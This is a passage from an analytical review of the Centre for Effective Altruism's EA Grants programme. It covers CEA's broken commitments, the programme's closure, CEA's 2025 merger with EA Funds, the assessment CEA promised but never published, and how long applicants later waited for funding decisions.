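CEA later stopped keeping its internal list of commitments. Dalton told the 2022 reviewer that the list and other measures had mostly solved the problem of broken promises, and that keeping a list, public or private, was no longer a priority because CEA now tried to avoid making public commitments. The reviewer, a severe critic, agreed that CEA had become more reliable since 2019. But in July 2020 CEA said it expected to reopen applications for Community Building Grants around January 2021, then postponed this and gave no new information about timing until March. It had made much the same mistake with EA Grants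 in early 2019. CEA does not say when it adopted its rule about timelines, so this episode may have been a breach of the rule or one of the reasons for it.

The reviewer also doubted that the rule was a good one, because people still have to plan around CEA and will guess if it gives no dates. The reviewer wanted cautious estimates with wide ranges, and prompt updates when CEA fell behind. Dalton replied that people could coordinate with CEA well enough, since it announced events once it had confirmed a venue and would tell people about any major change to its routine work. He said it had only stopped promising particular improvements by particular dates. The reviewer accepted that coordination had improved, but thought CEA underestimated how reluctant others were to compete with it. Dalton then said he knew of cases since 2019 in which CEA had discouraged people from working in an area,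 and called this a significant but mostly inadvertent mistake.

For a grantmaker, the reviewer's proposal seems better. Much of the harm in 2018 came from dates and budgets that CEA did not update after its plans slipped. Publishing fewer dates and budgets reduces that risk, but someone deciding whether to leave a job or start a rival fund needs some estimate of when money will be available.

### Closing the program or repairing it

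In November 2019, Ross thought EA Grants was doing good, particularly now that CEA had resolved most of the program's old problems, but she doubted that its role was distinct enough. Many of the same people were applying to EA Funds, which she thought could make many of the grants she wanted to make if it had more money and staff. CEA's need to focus was another reason not to keep a separate program.

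Ross did see some gaps that other funders in the movement had left. EA Grants could decide urgent requests very quickly, find people outside Britain and the United States, and approach talented people who had not thought of applying. She had tried all three on a small scale, and was testing whether EA Funds could handle urgent requests too. She did not report the results in her closure notice the following April.

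In November 2019, an anonymous commenter worried that CEA was about to waste the payment system it had only just got working, and asked whether EA Funds could use it. The commenter also expected individuals to lose out, especially those working on global poverty.

Some of the new capacity probably remained useful, since CEA went on providing operational support to EA Funds after the two separated. The fear for individuals proved right in some fields and wrong in others. The Long-Term Future Fund, the part of EA Funds that came to focus mostly on risks from AI, made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) by its outgoing chair, Asya Bergal. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) put the fund's total since 2017 at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million. The average grant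 was about $42,000, close to the $39,000 average in EA Grants' referral round, but the fund made many more grants.

This doesn't show that closing EA Grants was right, because the whole movement had more money to give away in 2021 and 2022. It also didn't help people with small projects in global health. In 2026 EA Funds' global health fund was still making grants recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. To settle the question, someone would have to find people who would have applied to EA Grants in 2020 and 2021 and ask how many got money elsewhere, but nobody seems to have done this.

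CEA has since reversed part of its decision to do less by merging with EA Funds on 1 July 2025. Both had belonged to Effective Ventures, a larger legal entity that was winding down, and they left it as a single organization. calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025) announced the plan in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. (calebp is Caleb Parikh, who then led EA Funds.) They understood that CEA had spun off EA Funds in 2020 to give both a narrower focus, partly to avoid repeating earlier operational and communications mistakes. They accepted that CEA would lose some focus by taking it back, but argued that CEA had become a much sturdier organization. In 2025, CEA grew from 42 to 66 core staff and its operations team from 5 to 16, according to Robinson and Howie (2026), in *Building sustainable momentum*.

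If that argument is right, the trouble in 2019 came more from having only 20 people to run CEA's projects than from the number of projects. Hiring more staff might then have saved EA Grants, though it isn't clear that CEA could have found them in time.

CEA has not added the merger to its mistakes page, which it last updated in January 2024 and now labels "not actively maintained". CEA still describes EA Funds there as independent, and presents the 2020 separation as a step towards fixing several of the funds' old problems, including slow payouts and out-of-date balances.

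### Whether CEA owed the public an assessment

The Centre for Effective Altruism admits that it publicly committed several times to assessing its EA Grants but never published an assessment. It thinks regular assessment would "very likely have produced a more effective programme". According to the 2022 reviewer, CEA told people who asked that the assessment would happen but that it had not decided who would do it.

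Ross made the most specific promise. She was writing up the grants she had evaluated since she arrived, and planned to publish the write-up on the EA Forum and CEA's blog and link to it from her November 2019 post. The reviewer says it never appeared, and her post still describes it as unfinished. The only overall assessment of the program's grants is therefore her remark that they had a "mixed track record". She didn't indicate how many were good or bad.

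The reviewer asked CEA to publish whatever findings it had on the grants. The reviewer argued that even a count of how many grants Ross had found exciting, promising, worrying or impossible to judge would have been useful, particularly if CEA also broke it down by cause and showed whether the referral round had done better than the open ones. CEA had said that one aim of the program was to produce information others could learn from. Outsiders could not evaluate the whole program themselves, because CEA had published a list of grantees only for the 2017 round. From that list, the reviewer thought that some grants had clearly met their goals, including the largest, to the discussion site LessWrong, but found it less obvious that a program teaching rationality to 12-to-14-year-olds had.

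Dalton declined to produce a public report. He wrote that EA Grants had "clearly had serious issues" and was too far from a well-run program for other grantmakers to learn much from it. He said that the board and the main grantmakers knew how it had gone and could ask for more, and that others had since run better experiments of the same kind. In his view, a proper report would take valuable staff time, while a basic one would take less time but be even less useful.

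He took a similar view of CEA's work in general. Its board and funders sent critical feedback roughly every week and appraised his performance every year, and much of CEA's work relied on information that was hard to discuss in public. He thought public evaluations mattered most for organizations that claimed to have rigorous evidence that they were extremely cost-effective and asked the public for a lot of money. He guessed that about a fifth of the movement's organizations fit this description, but said he had made the number up. The reviewer thought charities in a movement built on evaluating charities should publish at least as much as similar charities outside it.

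Dalton's argument about the effort required is reasonable for a full study of old grants, but much weaker for the short version. CEA had announced only 44 grants from the first two rounds and Ross had already reviewed the program, so counting her categories should not have taken long, unless she had kept no notes. CEA had also asked the public to donate to EA Grants, even if nearly all the money later came from one donor. It had promised a report too, which was a reason to publish one regardless of how useful it would have been in 2022.

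The reviewer used only public information but found mistakes that CEA's staff had not known about, which is also some evidence that private oversight was not enough. Dalton agreed that readers would find interesting things if CEA published more, but doubted that doing so would be worthwhile. A grantmaker who had seen the internal review could help settle the matter by saying whether the review had changed any later decisions.

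CEA also gives the lack of assessment as a reason for closing the program, saying that other grantmakers, which it doesn't name, had better ways of learning from past grants. If it meant EA Funds, the evidence is not public, because the reviewer found in 2022 that EA Funds had never published an assessment of its past grants.

The reviewer had suggested that CEA hire staff solely to evaluate its programs. Dalton said such a job was already on a list of possible hires, but that he had been right to fill operational jobs first. In January 2026 CEA hired a director of strategy, Rory Fenton, who also leads its monitoring and evaluation.

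### Whether applicants fared better afterwards

Ross sent applicants to EA Funds, so its record is the nearest thing to a test of CEA's decision. The test is imperfect because the funds had different managers and far more applications, and were independent of CEA's management from 2020 to 2025. Also, almost all the figures measure how long decisions took, whereas the worst delays at EA Grants came after CEA had approved the grants.

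In 2021 EA Funds stopped holding rounds and let people apply at any time. It aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all within 42. Bergal later reported that the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, so fewer than half of its applicants heard back within 21 days. The mean since the fund began was 54 days, because a few applicants had waited a very long time. Still, the typical applicant heard back sooner than under EA Grants, which in autumn 2018 had planned to take about seven weeks from the closing date and took longer than that.

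Unlucky applicants could fare just as badly. A psychotherapist applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports work to build the movement, and needed an answer by 24 November 2023. The applicant stopped taking new clients in case the money came through, and the matter was still open in March 2024. The manager handling the application apologized for the slow evaluation. Parikh apologized for the poor communication but disputed parts of the account. He said he had given target dates, not promises, and that the fund had rejected the original request in January and was checking whether it could legally pay for a different version. Some readers thought the applicant had taken an avoidable risk. Several others described their own long waits and unanswered emails.

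A manager at EA Funds responded that people who had applied in the previous 90 days had waited a median of 20 days and a mean of 25, and that applicants who filled in a feedback form had rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5. One reader pointed out that nobody who applied in the last 90 days can have waited longer than 90 days, so these averages leave out the worst cases. The reader suggested looking at older applications and publishing how long the slowest 5 percent took. The manager replied that counting only recently decided applications had made little difference, but agreed that a few very long delays made the whole experience much worse.

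Another applicant argued that missing a stated deadline matters more than taking a long time, so 85 days is fine if the fund said 90, but 35 is annoying if it said 30. EA Funds had moved in this direction by the end of 2023, when its application form gave only target response times, with a warning that the fund was too busy to meet them.

The 2025 merger caused a much longer wait. Effective Ventures and CEA stopped processing new grants in June and July while they reorganized. According to *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* (2025), anyone who applied after 9 May would have to wait until at least 1 August, so a person who applied on 10 May could not be paid for nearly 12 weeks. A staff member explained in the comments that fund managers would keep evaluating applications, but nobody would carry out the legal checks or make the payments. CEA had at least learned to announce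 a delay in advance, though it gave only nine days' notice of the cut-off.

After the pause, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund put registered charities first and asked everyone else, including the individuals EA Grants had existed to serve, to allow extra time, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (calebp, 2026) lists grants to individuals among the unusual grants that took up disproportionate time and exposed CEA to disproportionate risk. Parikh had found himself considering only grants that CEA could easily handle, and he said CEA was working on better processes for the unusual ones. EA Grants had also run into legal trouble, over tuition in 2017 and again during the 2019 review, so a full-time grantmaker and tidy records would probably not have been enough without legal help.

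But EA Funds had not adopted even the full-time staffing that CEA had thought essential for EA Grants. In 2025 it had two full-time employees, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. Loïc Watine became its director in January 2026. That April, he wrote in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that some applicants had "waited too long for decisions", particularly where staff were stretched, and concluded that each fund needed a full-time leader. More than six years earlier, Ross had blamed part-time management for much of the trouble at EA Grants.

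Watine's best example is the Animal Welfare Fund, which had had a full-time leader for just over a year and had gone from raising about $3 million a year to about $10 million. That is good evidence that full-time leaders help to raise money, but not much evidence that they answer applicants sooner. Comparing that fund's decision times with those of funds with part-time leaders would be a much better test, but CEA does not seem to have published such a comparison.

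There are no published decision times for 2026 yet. The Long-Term Future Fund closed that August, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Lundin called quick and reliable answers a top priority but would not give a target until the fund could commit to it, and warned that the first few months would be slower. The fund plans to report on its performance every quarter, starting before the end of 2026, but the first report does not seem to have appeared as of early December.
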